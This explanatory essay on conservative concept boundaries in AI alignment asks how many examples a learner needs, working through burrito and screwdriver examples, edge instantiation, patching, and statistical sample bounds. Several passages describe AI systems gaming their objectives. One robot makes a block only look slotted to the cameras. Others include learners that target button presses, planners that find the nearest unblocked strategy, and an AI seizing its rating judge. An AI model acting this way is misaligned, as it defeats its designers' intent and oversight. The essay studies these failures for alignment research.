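# How many examples are needed to learn a tight concept boundary over world states and plans

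## What is a tight concept boundary, and what is being counted?

In machine learning, a concept is a rule for deciding which cases belong to a category, and a learner infers the rule from examples. Many rules usually fit the same examples. A tight concept boundary is a rule that covers the known good examples and generalises to new ones, but otherwise accepts as few cases as possible. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, took up the idea in the mid-2010s under the name "conservative concepts". They hoped that an AI confined to such a boundary would reach its goals in ordinary ways. Whether that is practical depends partly on how many examples are needed to learn the boundary.

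Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, introduces the idea with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and answers seven queries about it. 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the set, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers". "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and is far narrower. "Primes between 3 and 19" is slightly more complex and narrower again. The narrowest rule that fits is the list "3, 5, 13 and 19". The proposal is to look for a rule that is both simple and narrow. Requiring tightness excludes −1 and 9^999, which are odd but otherwise nothing like the examples, and requiring simplicity keeps the learner from just listing the positive examples.

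### Burritos, and what the boundary is drawn around

The same page gives a practical version, the burrito problem. An AI sees five burritos and five other objects, then has to make something that is both a burrito and safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups will not include a condition about poison, because none of the five counterexamples was a poisoned burrito. If the designers add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a counterexample, the AI might learn to avoid botulinum but still use ricin, and if they add ricin, it might still use radioactive iodine. A tight boundary relies on the good examples instead. None of the five burritos is poisonous, or dangerous in ways nobody thought to list, so a narrow enough rule around them should exclude those dangers without anyone naming them. The rule still has to include a sixth burrito that isn't molecularly identical to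 any of the five.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a system trained on detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it learns the simplest concept, it may make extremely tiny screwdrivers, because they are cheap to produce. If it learns a perfectly minimal concept, it may be unable to make any screwdriver, because it cannot copy a training example to the precision of the scan. They concede that nobody has settled what a "reasonable" conservative concept is, or whether the intuitive notion picks out a natural kind. This makes it hard to say how many examples are needed, because the number depends on what would count as success.

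It also depends on what the cases are. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical photographs, and then no boundary over images can separate them, however many images the learner sees. Arbital therefore places the boundary over the causes of sense data such as photographs. The cases are then world states, which describe how things are at one moment as values of many variables.

When a learner can model the causes of its labels as well as the images, more data can make it more likely to learn the wrong concept. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines one person placing objects on a pedestal while a second presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. A chain of causes runs from the strawberry through the second person's judgement to the button, and the AI could learn a concept located at any link. The later links fit the labels better because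 they also account for mistakes. If the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf a strawberry, a concept about button presses still fits that label, while a concept about fruit does not. A sufficiently capable learner trained only to fit the labels will therefore learn "whatever gets the button pressed", which a convincing plastic strawberry satisfies. A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* relays a small real case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there, but the robot positioned the block so that it only looked slotted to the cameras. As the commenter recalls, adding data on the robot's joint positions fixed the problem.

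Even a boundary over world states leaves out how the AI reaches those states. A plan is a sequence of actions, and together with the states it passes through, it forms a trajectory. Two plans can produce the same burrito, one by buying ingredients and cooking them and the other by using newly invented nanomachines. Under Arbital's "conservative planning", the AI prefers the first plan because burritos are normally made that way. In another Arbital example, an AI watches human players run around in a game and then has to get a box to the far end of a room. It could fly, but a conservative plan keeps to the ground, as the players did. If no ordinary plan works as well, the AI could flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it.

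### Edge instantiation

A slightly loose boundary can do harm even if most of what it accepts is fine, because a planner does not pick at random from what the boundary accepts. Optimisers tend to satisfy a goal description with an extreme, atypical instance, which is called edge instantiation. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and would then take the result as their innate values. Critics answered that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* recounts the exchange, in which Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and that tiny pictures would not fool it. But the failure can happen even if the machine is not fooled. Smaller faces allow more faces, so if the learned concept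 includes tiny ones, a search for the greatest number of smiles will find them. Stuart Russell, in a passage that Taylor and colleagues quote, makes the general point that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values.

Banning each extreme as someone thinks of it works badly. A machine told to move no more than 50 kilograms of material while filling a cauldron may build other machines to flood the room. With a tight boundary, designers need not guess which variable will go to an extreme. The size of a face, the presence of a living head behind it and everything else the examples have in common should stay near their usual values. Arbital claims only a partial gain. An AI held to familiar kinds of smiles, produced by familiar means, might still hand out heroin, and a strong enough search might find whatever bad instance the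 boundary still lets through.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when the learned rule accepts a case that the true concept excludes, such as the molecular smiley face. A false rejection occurs when the rule rejects a case that the true concept includes, as in the system that cannot make a screwdriver.

The number game shows how the two trade off. Suppose the person had in mind the seven primes from 3 to 19, and each whole number from 1 to 30 is equally likely to be tested.

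| Learned rule | Numbers accepted, 1 to 30 | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 9 | 2 (9 and 15) | 0 |
| Primes between 3 and 19 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The bare list | 4 | 0 | 3 (7, 11 and 17) |

The bare list has no false acceptances, whatever set the person had in mind, as long as the answers were honest. But it also rejects every number the learner has not already seen. A learner needs no examples if only false acceptances count, because it can reject everything, or if only false rejections count, because it can accept everything. Asking how many examples are needed is therefore meaningful only when both kinds of error are limited.

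It also needs a distribution of test cases, meaning how likely each case is to come up. If the test numbers run to a million instead of 30, while the rules and the true concept stay the same, the bare list still wrongly rejects 7, 11 and 17. That is now three mistakes in a million, so its overall error looks negligible even though it rejects three of the seven numbers the person wanted. "Odd numbers" gets much worse, going from 8 mistakes in 30 to nearly one in two. Edible burritos are a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of atoms, so it makes more sense to measure false rejections as a share of the true instances than as a share of everything. The choice is harder for false acceptances, which can be counted among the things that kitchens produce, among all arrangements of atoms, or among the candidates that a planner proposes. A boundary that does well on the first count may do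 terribly on the last.

Standard guarantees in learning theory cover test cases that come from the same distribution as the training cases. *Conservative classifiers* (Taylor, 2015) gives the example of a system that learns moral judgement from ordinary problems and then has to decide whether to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces. Doing well on the ordinary problems does not guarantee that the system will make this decision correctly.

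An objection in the comments to Arbital's page is that a conservative concept is just a simple classifier with a heavy penalty on false acceptances, say a hundred times the penalty on false rejections. The reply was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. The arithmetic supports the reply. If none of the training cases is a poisoned burrito, a rule that would admit poison and a rule that would not both make zero false acceptances in training, so neither incurs the penalty, however heavy it is. The penalty helps only if the two rules classify some training case differently.

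A tight boundary can also turn accidental features of the training examples into requirements. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a deliberately contrived example in which a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 throughout the food supply, so every training burrito is unusually radioactive. A boundary that fits those burritos tightly enough would reject a perfectly good burrito made from normal ingredients because it isn't radioactive enough.

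Both errors presuppose a true concept, which Christiano (2016), in a comment on the burrito problem, suggested could be defined in two ways. It might be whatever the designers intended by "burrito", with the AI left to generalise as they would wish, an approach Christiano felt hopeless about. Or it might be whatever a particular judge, some process that people can run, would call a burrito given enough time. Yudkowsky was puzzled by this ranking, because generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than building a judge able to detect every poison. Whichever approach is safer, using a judge makes the counting better defined. People can put a disputed case to the judge to see whether the learned rule got it wrong, whereas an intention may have no definite answer for cases its owner never imagined.

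### Sample complexity and its terms

The sample complexity m(ε, δ) is the smallest number of examples, drawn from a distribution D over cases, that gives a learner a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A rule's error is the probability that it disagrees with the true concept on a case from D, which is the probability of a false acceptance plus the probability of a false rejection. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training sets must lead to a rule that is wrong on no more than 1% of cases. The δ allows for unrepresentative training sets, such as one in which all the burritos happen to be vegetarian. A single ε is too coarse for a tight boundary because it treats accepting a poisoned burrito and refusing a safe one as equal errors, so it is better to set a separate tolerance for each.

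Theorists usually require the same m to work for every distribution and every concept in a concept class, the set of rules that they assume includes the true concept. How much can be learned from the examples depends heavily on this class. If it contains every possible set of numbers, the seven answers in Arbital's game don't show whether 7 or 11 fits the true rule. But if it contains only rules of the form "odd numbers between a and b", every rule that fits the positive examples accepts all the odd numbers from 3 to 19, including 7 and 11. Learning theorists call that set of odd numbers the closure of the positive examples.

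The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Lecture notes from the University of Washington illustrate this with intervals on a line, which are rules of the form "accept x if a ≤ x ≤ b". Intervals can label the points 2 and 5 in all four ways: the interval from 1 to 3 accepts only 2, the interval from 4 to 6 accepts only 5, the interval from 1 to 6 accepts both, and the interval from 8 to 9 accepts neither. If we add the point 8, no interval can accept 2 and 8 without also accepting 5. The same problem arises for any three points, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. The class "odd numbers between a and b" also has VC dimension 2, while the class of all sets of numbers can label any collection in any way and has infinite VC dimension.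 The VC dimension need not match the number of adjustable parameters. Rules that accept a number according to the sign of a sine wave have only one parameter, the wave's frequency, but their VC dimension is infinite.

Nonparametric learning assumes no particular form of rule, only smoothness, meaning that cases close to one another usually get the same label. A simple nonparametric version of a tight boundary would accept anything within some small distance of a known good example. How well this works depends on how distance is measured. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an earlier treatment of the burrito problem, notes that of all the arrangements of atoms closer to one particular training burrito than to any other, the vast majority would be toxic to humans. The commenter calls the acceptable burritos "a really narrow and twisty target" and adds that other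 ways of representing the concept, such as by the organic molecules a burrito contains, would make the target easier to find.

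## Why do some writers expect that no feasible number of examples will do?

Pessimism about learning from examples rests on three claims that people often conflate. The first is that there are too many possible concepts for any feasible amount of data to identify the right one. The second is that the acceptable cases are a thin, irregular sliver of all possible cases, and that a case can be fatal in many separate ways. The third is that whenever designers exclude one bad case, a similar one remains. Treated as one, these claims suggest that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Only the first claim has been quantified, and it is about a kind of learner that nobody proposes to build.

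### Counting concepts

Yudkowsky's essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) starts from a textbook exercise, learning which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, while temperature, humidity and wind have two values each, so there are 24 possible days. In a simple rule language, each rule either requires a particular value for an attribute or leaves it open, as in "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind". This language has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 rules, plus one that rejects every day, but it cannot express "sunny or warm". A language that could express every concept would need a rule for every possible set of days, or 2^24 = 16,777,216 rules.

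A learner that considers all 16,777,216 concepts possible cannot generalise. After it has seen 23 of the 24 days, two concepts still fit, and they disagree about the last day. The same is true with forty yes-or-no attributes, which give 2^40 cases (about 1.1 trillion) and 2^(2^40) concepts. Tolerating some error barely helps, because the learner can only guess about unseen cases and will get half of them wrong on average. To be wrong on only 1% of equally likely cases, it has to see 98% of them.

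A learner needs far fewer examples with the simple language. If each example rules out half of the remaining rules, the number of examples needed is only the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules.

| Attributes | Possible cases | Rules in the simple language | Examples needed, simple language | Examples needed, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four tennis attributes | 24 | 109 | 7 | 24 |
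| The same, plus water temperature | 48 | 325 | 9 | 48 |
| Forty yes-or-no attributes | 1.1 trillion | about 10^19 | 64 | 1.1 trillion |

Yudkowsky concludes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias", meaning the assumptions a learner has before it sees any data. In the last row, choosing the simple language reduces the number of examples needed from about a trillion to 64.

This is a sound argument against learners with no assumptions. Yudkowsky uses it to argue for drawing simple boundaries, which is also part of the conservative-concept proposal. It supports pessimism only if no small class of rules contains the concept people want. The figure of 64 holds only if the simple language can express the true rule. If the true rule is "sunny or warm", which that language can't express, no number of examples will be enough for the learner to find it.

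### A thin and irregular target

Almost none of the ways to arrange a burrito's atoms are edible, which was the point of the comment about a "narrow and twisty target" under *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Another Arbital page, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, suggests that this is easy to overlook because "poisonous" is one word, so "make a burrito, but not a poisonous one" feels like adding one condition. In molecular terms, though, nonpoisonous substances fill "a very squiggly volume". The argument extends to everything else people care about. If human values have no short description, examples that people have labelled "not the kind we mean" are unlikely to cover every dimension along which things can go wrong.

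But a thin target need not be hard to learn. Suppose a case is good only if each of forty yes-or-no attributes has one particular value. That is one case in a trillion. A learner that knows the rule is a list of required values, and has one good example, can change each attribute in turn and ask whether the result is still good. Forty questions settle the rule exactly. Without the good example the learner would be in trouble, because nearly every random case would be a bad one and would reveal almost nothing. (The 64-example estimate fails here for the same reason, since the examples no longer halve the remaining rules.)

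Many separate ways to be fatal don't require exponentially many examples either. If the learner needs one counterexample per poison, doubling the number of poisons only doubles the number of counterexamples. The number grows exponentially only if danger depends on combinations of substances in no regular way, so that twelve might be fatal together although any eleven of them are harmless. Some combinations, such as bleach and ammonia, do behave a bit like this. The pessimist would have to show that the irregularity continues through larger and larger combinations, and calling the boundary "squiggly" doesn't show that.

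A more serious problem is that the examples may leave out things the AI can make. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning*, a 2015 post about how to convey "good stuff" to an AI, imagines showing an AI millions of acceptable burritos, along with millions of bad burritos and other objects, and having it make something more like the good examples than the bad ones. The AI makes an excellent burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside. No example of either kind contains such a robot, so the robot reduces the burrito's resemblance to both groups equally, and in every other respect the burrito looks like the good ones. Millions more examples would not help, because they would all be things that people or nature can already produce, and the AI can build things that neither has.

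A tight boundary around good burritos can exclude one containing self-replicating robots, because no good burrito contains them. But the learner has to represent the robot as an important difference. In a scan of atoms, adding a robot changes far less than moving a bean does. If the learner goes by total distance, any boundary loose enough to allow beans in new places will also allow the robot, or a lethal dose of botulinum toxin. Better features would fix this, but more burritos measured in the same way wouldn't supply them.

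### Patching

Most of *Nearest unblocked strategy* concerns designers who correct an AI one mistake at a time. Suppose an AI told to make people happy plans to give them heroin, and the designers add a penalty for administering heroin. The AI's next-best plan is likely to be the most similar one that avoids the penalty, such as giving another drug, because similar plans share the features that made heroin score well. If the designers block that drug too, the AI may appear to behave well until it gains new options and finds another similar plan.

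The page limits this prediction to cases where three conditions hold. First, the AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for people to list all the neighbours of a bad plan. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a ban on the centre square excludes everything that works like the centre. Third, the designers must lack an exact test of success. Chess programs have one, since the rules define checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

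The page's only evidence is an analogy with people and companies, who often respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies with it. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds a case from early AI, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which played a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed to block its strategies, it found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

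The number of patches needed depends on how many bad plans each one removes. Suppose 2^40 bad plans score higher than the best good plan. If each patch removes one plan, the designers need about a trillion patches. If the AI generalises from each patch well enough to drop half of the remaining bad plans, they need about forty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could see enough sample patches to work out most of the others that people would want, including very different ones such as "Don't imprison small children", and whether it could do so without simply learning to manipulate the human. The post leaves both questions open. One reply was that people who patch today's much simpler systems know them well enough to write fairly general patches.

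The problem with patching is a reason not to rely on counterexamples. *Nearest unblocked strategy* ends by recommending something close to a tight boundary, where the AI would work within categories of approved plans and outcomes instead of being allowed anything not on a list of bans.

### The missing rate

None of these texts derives an exponential requirement for tight boundaries. Arbital's pages on edge instantiation and conservative concepts give no sample bound. Arbital introduces the idea with only five burritos, and a companion page imagines only 20 good burritos leading the AI to make a very similar 21st. The stated hope is that tightness will reduce the number of counterexamples needed. The "millions" in the robot story is a hypothetical amount of data that would still fail. *Communicating concepts in value learning* criticizes supervised learning for needing "huge amounts of labeled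 data", but gives no figure. Readers arrive at the exponential estimate by taking the rate for the learner with no assumptions and applying it to a proposal that assumes simplicity.

A more defensible argument for pessimism would say that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the concept's complexity, not exponentially. If the shortest description of the true concept takes a billion bits, there are roughly 2^1,000,000,000 concepts with descriptions of that length or less. Choosing among them takes about a billion examples, even if each example rules out half of the remaining concepts. Someone labelling one case a second without sleep would need 32 years, so a small team of designers could not realistically label that many. Whether this argument applies depends on how much of the description the learner already has from other sources.

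### Two early replies

Christiano distinguished learning the intended meaning of "burrito" from learning what a runnable judge would accept. For the judge version, he argued that any agent able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could earn high reward by using it to make things that are definitely burritos. If the concept is easy to learn, ordinary training should therefore find it, and designers need not build in conservatism separately. Yudkowsky objected that this seemed to assume a rating machine that the AI could not seize control of and that would catch even poisons unknown to its builders.

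Christiano answered that much depends on whether the judge has to be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker, and he thought the second more likely. A judge that examines just 1% of the burritos can use 50 times the maker's resources on each one and increase total resource use by only half. That is reasonable for a training signal, but less comforting if one mistake can kill, since a given poisoned burrito would go unexamined 99 times out of 100. Christiano said the biggest open problem for the approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

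The other reply, that a heavy penalty on false acceptances would do the same job, came with a formula. Commenters on Arbital proposed that the learner minimise this quantity:

100(1 − λ) × (false acceptance rate) + (1 − λ) × (false rejection rate) + λ × (complexity of the rule)

Here λ sets how much simplicity matters. The penalty does not protect a learner that settles on one rule against a poison that never appears in training. But the objection is stronger for a learner that keeps several rules and weighs them by plausibility. If accepting a bad case is a hundred times as bad as rejecting a good one, that learner should accept a burrito only when the probability that it is good exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. It should then refuse a burrito that it thinks has a 2% chance of being poisoned, even if no training burrito was poisoned, provided it has considered a rule that excludes the poison.

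The commenter who wrote out the formula thought that any real difference between conservative concepts and this penalty would have to involve detecting ambiguity. They cited KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner must either answer correctly or admit that it doesn't know. On that view, a designer should also count how often the learner has to ask.

### After language models

*Communicating concepts in value learning* called for a learner that could pick up a concept from a few labelled examples and use unlabelled data to fill in the gaps. Developers now train language models in roughly this way, first on a vast amount of text and then on far fewer labelled examples. If a model has already learned a million human concepts from the text, including the right one, twenty examples that each halve the candidates are enough to pick it out. This is consistent with the counting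 argument, because the learner's prior knowledge has already ruled out nearly all the possible concepts.

Many pessimists accept that models grasp human concepts. In answer to a critic, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope has argued that human values are easy features for a network to learn and connect to its decisions. The critic replied that AI's ability to figure out what humans want "was never under dispute", and that the question was whether AI would care. Pope responded that the claim had always been about caring, because it concerned which features a network learns early and bases its decisions on.

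The same split appears in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), describes their worry as one about alien motives. Training might produce a mix of strange drives that happen to earn reward, and these could lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or on unfamiliar inputs. Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but is less worried than they are. A system could represent "safe burrito" perfectly and still have this problem, so a bound on the examples needed to learn the concept would not resolve the concern.

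Miles (2022) argues in *Robert Miles's Shortform* that extending human concepts to new cases requires human values, so designers can't avoid the harder problem by teaching only the concepts. A comment on *Producing similar AI-human concept spaces* gives an example in which an AI agrees with people that familiar kinds of suffering are bad, but has a lot of freedom in how it classifies something that only nanotechnology makes possible and that human brains can't fully understand. People may be unable to label such a case even if the AI asks. One reply proposed models that are confident about some moral judgements and either unsure about the edge cases or unable to judge them at all.

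## Do exponential sample requirements carry over to discrete states and plans?

Exponential sample requirements carry over to discrete states and plans for a learner that relies on nearby cases being alike. The exponential bounds in nonparametric statistics make only that assumption, and don't treat every possible concept as equally plausible. They apply to points in continuous space, but counting discrete states and plans directly gives numbers just as large. However, the assumption often fails in the discrete case, because changing one step can make a good plan fatal.

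### Twenty continuous variables

A probability density describes how thickly examples fall in each part of a space. It is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how steeply it can change. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) gives the standard rate for learning such a density in d dimensions. With n examples, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+2)). Error means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the learned and true densities assign to the same set of cases. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about (1/ε)^(d+2) examples, which is 10^22 for twenty variables and an error of 0.1. The formula omits a constant that depends on d, and a more careful bound multiplies the figure by d^d, which brings it to about 10^48.

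The exponent comes from counting boxes. Dividing each of the twenty variables into ten slices splits the space into 10^20 small boxes. If the density is smooth, it barely changes inside a box, so the learner needs only one number per box. Estimating that number to within about 10% takes around 100 examples, since the relative error of a count of k is about 1/√k. Smoothness gives the learner no information about distant boxes, so every box needs its own 100 examples, for a total of 10^22.

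The bound assumes a meaningful distance between cases and a density that is smooth with respect to that distance. In general, no learner that assumes only these two things can beat this rate, but Vandermeulen and colleagues show that the exponent falls if the variables depend on one another only in limited ways.

Learning a tight boundary doesn't require learning the whole density. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, Scott and Nowak (2006) study the closer problem of finding the smallest region that contains at least a fraction α of the good cases. The choice of α caps false rejections, and keeping the region small reduces false acceptances. The designer must also supply a reference measure, which defines the size of each region. Choosing this measure amounts to choosing the distribution over which false acceptances are measured. If the region's boundary is Lipschitz, the error typically shrinks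 as n^(−1/d), so reaching an error of 0.1 with twenty variables takes 10^20 examples. That is a hundred times fewer than learning the density requires, but still far too many to collect.

### A ball around each example

If a tight boundary accepts anything within a distance r of a known good example, the accepted region is a union of balls. Devroye and Wise proposed this rule in 1980 for regions that aren't convex. According to *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019), its error with n examples in d dimensions shrinks as (log n / n)^(1/d) if the region has a smooth edge and examples don't thin out near it. Error here is the greatest distance from any point in either the learned or the true region to the other region.

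The balls have to be large enough to leave no gaps. Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, give this minimum radius:

r = (2 log n / (n δ ω))^(1/d)

Here ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and δ is the lowest ratio of probability to volume among small balls centred in the region. If a million examples are distributed evenly through a twenty-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, r has to exceed 0.71, even if we ignore the corners, which require a larger r. A ball of that radius at the centre of the cube sticks out through every face, so the boundary is far from tight. Reducing r to 0.1 would take about 4 × 10^23 examples.

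The formula also needs δ to be greater than zero. Statisticians call this condition standardness, and it rules out regions with very thin spikes. Cholaquidis and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to determine whether a distribution meets it. So you can't tell, even from a large sample of good burritos, whether the region of acceptable burritos has a thin spike that the balls will miss.

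### Accepting only what has been seen

With yes-or-no variables there may be no smoothness to appeal to. The most cautious rule is then the bare list of cases already seen. Its false-rejection rate is the missing mass, which is the total probability of the good cases that haven't turned up yet. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give its expected value after t examples as

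Σ p(1 − p)^t

where the sum runs over all the good cases and p is the probability of each one. A good case adds to the total to the extent that it is likely to come up next, p, and likely to have been absent from the first t examples, (1 − p)^t.

If a state has forty yes-or-no variables, and all 2^40 combinations are good and equally likely, the missing mass after a million examples is (1 − 2^−40)^1,000,000, or about 99.9999%. The rule would need about 5 trillion examples to get its false-rejection rate down to 1%. There are 10^20 possible plans with twenty steps and ten possible actions at each step, so under the same assumptions, reaching 1% would take 4.6 × 10^20 examples.

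Berend and Kontorovich prove that when there are fewer examples than possible cases, the missing mass is largest if all cases are equally probable. If the number of possible cases is infinite, there is no worst distribution, because for any rate of decline, some distribution's missing mass declines more slowly.

Designers can at least estimate with little effort how badly the rule is doing. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of examples that appear exactly once. In the forty-variable case, there is about a 63% chance that a million examples contain no repeats. The estimate is then 100%, which is almost exactly right. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For a million examples, that means a typical error under 0.08 percentage points, however many possible cases there are. The estimate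 is less useful for distinguishing a missing mass of one in a million from one in a billion. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a reliably small relative error for every distribution.

Learning how probable each case is takes more examples than learning which cases occur. For N possible cases and an error of ε, it takes on the order of N/ε² examples, and Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020) cite a matching lower bound in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*. With 10^20 plans and an error of 0.1, that gives 10^22 examples, the same as for twenty continuous variables. The two agree because the continuous bound came from cutting each variable into ten slices, and slices multiply the number of cases just as actions do. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) counts a finite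 problem as learnable only if the number of examples grows polynomially with log N, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write down one case. One of these plans takes 67 bits, and a requirement proportional to the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of bits, so it falls far short of that standard.

### Covering the space with small balls

A rule that generalises a little should do better. For yes-or-no variables, a natural distance is the Hamming distance, the number of variables on which two cases differ. Suppose the rule accepts every state within two flips of a known good example. Each example then covers 821 states, counting itself, the 40 states one flip away and the 780 states two flips away. Covering all 2^40 states takes at least 2^40/821, or about 1.3 billion, examples, and that many would be enough only if no two examples covered the same state.

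The same calculation works for plans. Changing a step means choosing one of nine other actions, so 20 × 9 = 180 plans are one change away and 190 × 81 = 15,390 are two changes away.

| Space | Possible cases | Cases within two changes | Balls needed to cover the space | Changes allowed if a million balls must cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty yes-or-no variables | 1.1 × 10^12 | 821 | at least 1.3 × 10^9 | at least 6 of 40 |
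| Twenty steps, ten actions | 10^20 | 15,571 | at least 6.4 × 10^15 | at least 10 of 20 |

The last column shows how loose the rule must become when the number of examples is fixed. A million example plans can cover the plan space only if the rule accepts plans that differ from an example in half their steps.

Random examples do worse than carefully placed ones. After a million random examples, the two-flip rule still rejects about 99.93% of the forty-variable states, compared with 99.9999% for the rule that accepts only states found in the examples.

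Edit distance may suit plans better, because it also counts insertions and deletions. If someone inserts a pause near the start of a plan and drops the last step, almost every action moves by one place, but the new plan is only two edits from the old one. Switching to edit distance adds fewer than 4,000 plans of the same length to each ball, so covering the space still takes at least 5 × 10^15 balls.

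The Good–Turing trick also works for balls. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, estimates the false-rejection rate of the union of balls as the share of examples that have no other example within distance r. With n examples, the typical error is at most √(7/n) in any number of dimensions, or about 0.26 percentage points for a million examples. A designer can therefore estimate, from good examples alone, roughly what share of good cases a given radius will reject.

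Predicting that rate before collecting the examples is harder. Maurer constructs a distribution in which almost every case lies on a very high-dimensional sphere, far from almost every other case, while one case sits at the centre, close to all of them. The balls cover everything if the examples include the central case, and almost nothing otherwise.

None of this measures false acceptances. Good examples that lie close together don't reveal whether the space between them is safe.

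### One fatal step

The covering counts rely on cases near a good one also being good, which is often false for plans. Suppose that step 12 of a twenty-step plan for making a burrito is to turn off the gas. If someone replaces that step with "wait", the gas stays on, even though the other nineteen steps are unchanged. In continuous space, a designer can shrink a ball that includes something bad. But two different plans of the same length must differ by at least one whole step, so the only safe ball around the original plan contains just that plan, and the rule again accepts only the plans in its examples.

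Maurer describes an anomaly detector that accepts anything within a distance γ of a normal example. It explicitly assumes that every normal case is more than γ away from every anomalous one. If a single substitution can turn a normal case into a fatal one, the two are only 1 apart in Hamming distance, so the assumption fails for any γ of 1 or more.

The number of bad plans the learner accepts depends on the true rule. Suppose one of the ten actions is fatal wherever it appears, and every plan without it is fine. The ball of radius two around a good plan then contains 12,321 good plans and 3,250 fatal ones, so about a fifth of the plans the learner accepts around each example are fatal. The learner would also need roughly a quadrillion such balls to cover the good plans.

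A learner could instead pick up this rule very easily by noting which actions occur in good plans and allowing only those. Five good plans supply a hundred steps, and if such plans use the nine safe actions about equally often, the chance that all nine appear is above 99.9%. The learner then has exactly the right rule after five examples. However, it must assume from the start that safety depends only on which actions a plan contains, so it could not learn a rule about turning off the gas at the right moment.

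The extreme case is a rule under which changing any one variable reverses the label. One such rule is parity, which labels a list of yes-or-no values by whether the number of yeses is even. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux study a learner that places a bell-shaped bump of fixed width on some of its examples, gives each bump a positive or negative weight, and classifies a new case by the sign of the total. They prove that to get parity right on every case of d variables, this learner needs at least 2^(d−1) bumps and therefore at least that many examples, which is about 550 billion for forty variables.

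Most small changes to a recipe do no harm, so real plans aren't like parity. A more directly applicable result from Bengio and colleagues is that learners that spread labels from labelled cases to their unlabelled neighbours can't produce more separate regions of constant label than they have labelled examples. If fatal plans form many separate regions among the good ones, such a learner needs at least one labelled example for each region it is to mark as fatal.

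### Real states are not uniform

The counts are also too pessimistic because they treat all combinations of forty yes-or-no variables as equally likely. Real variables tend to have usual values. For example, the fridge is nearly always on and the front door is nearly always shut.

Cohen and colleagues measure how much this helps by adding up the square roots of the cases' probabilities and squaring the total. The result is N if N cases are equally likely, and smaller if some are much more likely than others. It replaces N in the number of examples needed to learn the distribution (after setting aside a small tail of very rare cases). The table applies this measure to forty independent variables, with every combination that occurs counted as good. The last column is for the rule that accepts only combinations that appeared in the examples.

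| How often each variable has its usual value | Effective number of cases | Good cases rejected after a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 trillion | 99.9999% |
| 90% | 146 million | 35% |
| 99% | about 1,400 | 0.4% |

In the bottom row, a rule that can't generalise at all wrongly rejects only about one good case in 250, because good cases keep repeating. The effective number of cases still grows exponentially, but more slowly. Each extra variable multiplies it by 2 in the top row, by 1.6 in the middle row and by about 1.2 in the bottom row. With 400 variables instead of 40, the bottom row would have more than 10^31 effective cases. A detailed description of a kitchen has many more than 400 variables, so skewed probabilities won't make the bare list practical unless the variables are also correlated.

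They often do. Maurer points out that the processes behind real data tend to have far fewer degrees of freedom than the data has measurements. Bengio and colleagues note that if the cases lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside the larger space, the dimension of the surface is what matters for a method that compares near neighbours.

Scott and Nowak show that if only d′ of the d variables are relevant, their method reaches a rate of about n^(−1/d′), even when the relevant variables aren't identified in advance. With three relevant variables out of twenty, an error of 0.1 takes on the order of a thousand examples instead of 10^20, ignoring constants and logarithms. But a variable is irrelevant only if the density stays the same across that variable's whole range. The saving therefore applies to variables like the colour of the plate, but not to the amount of botulinum toxin in a burrito,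 which is close to zero in every good example.

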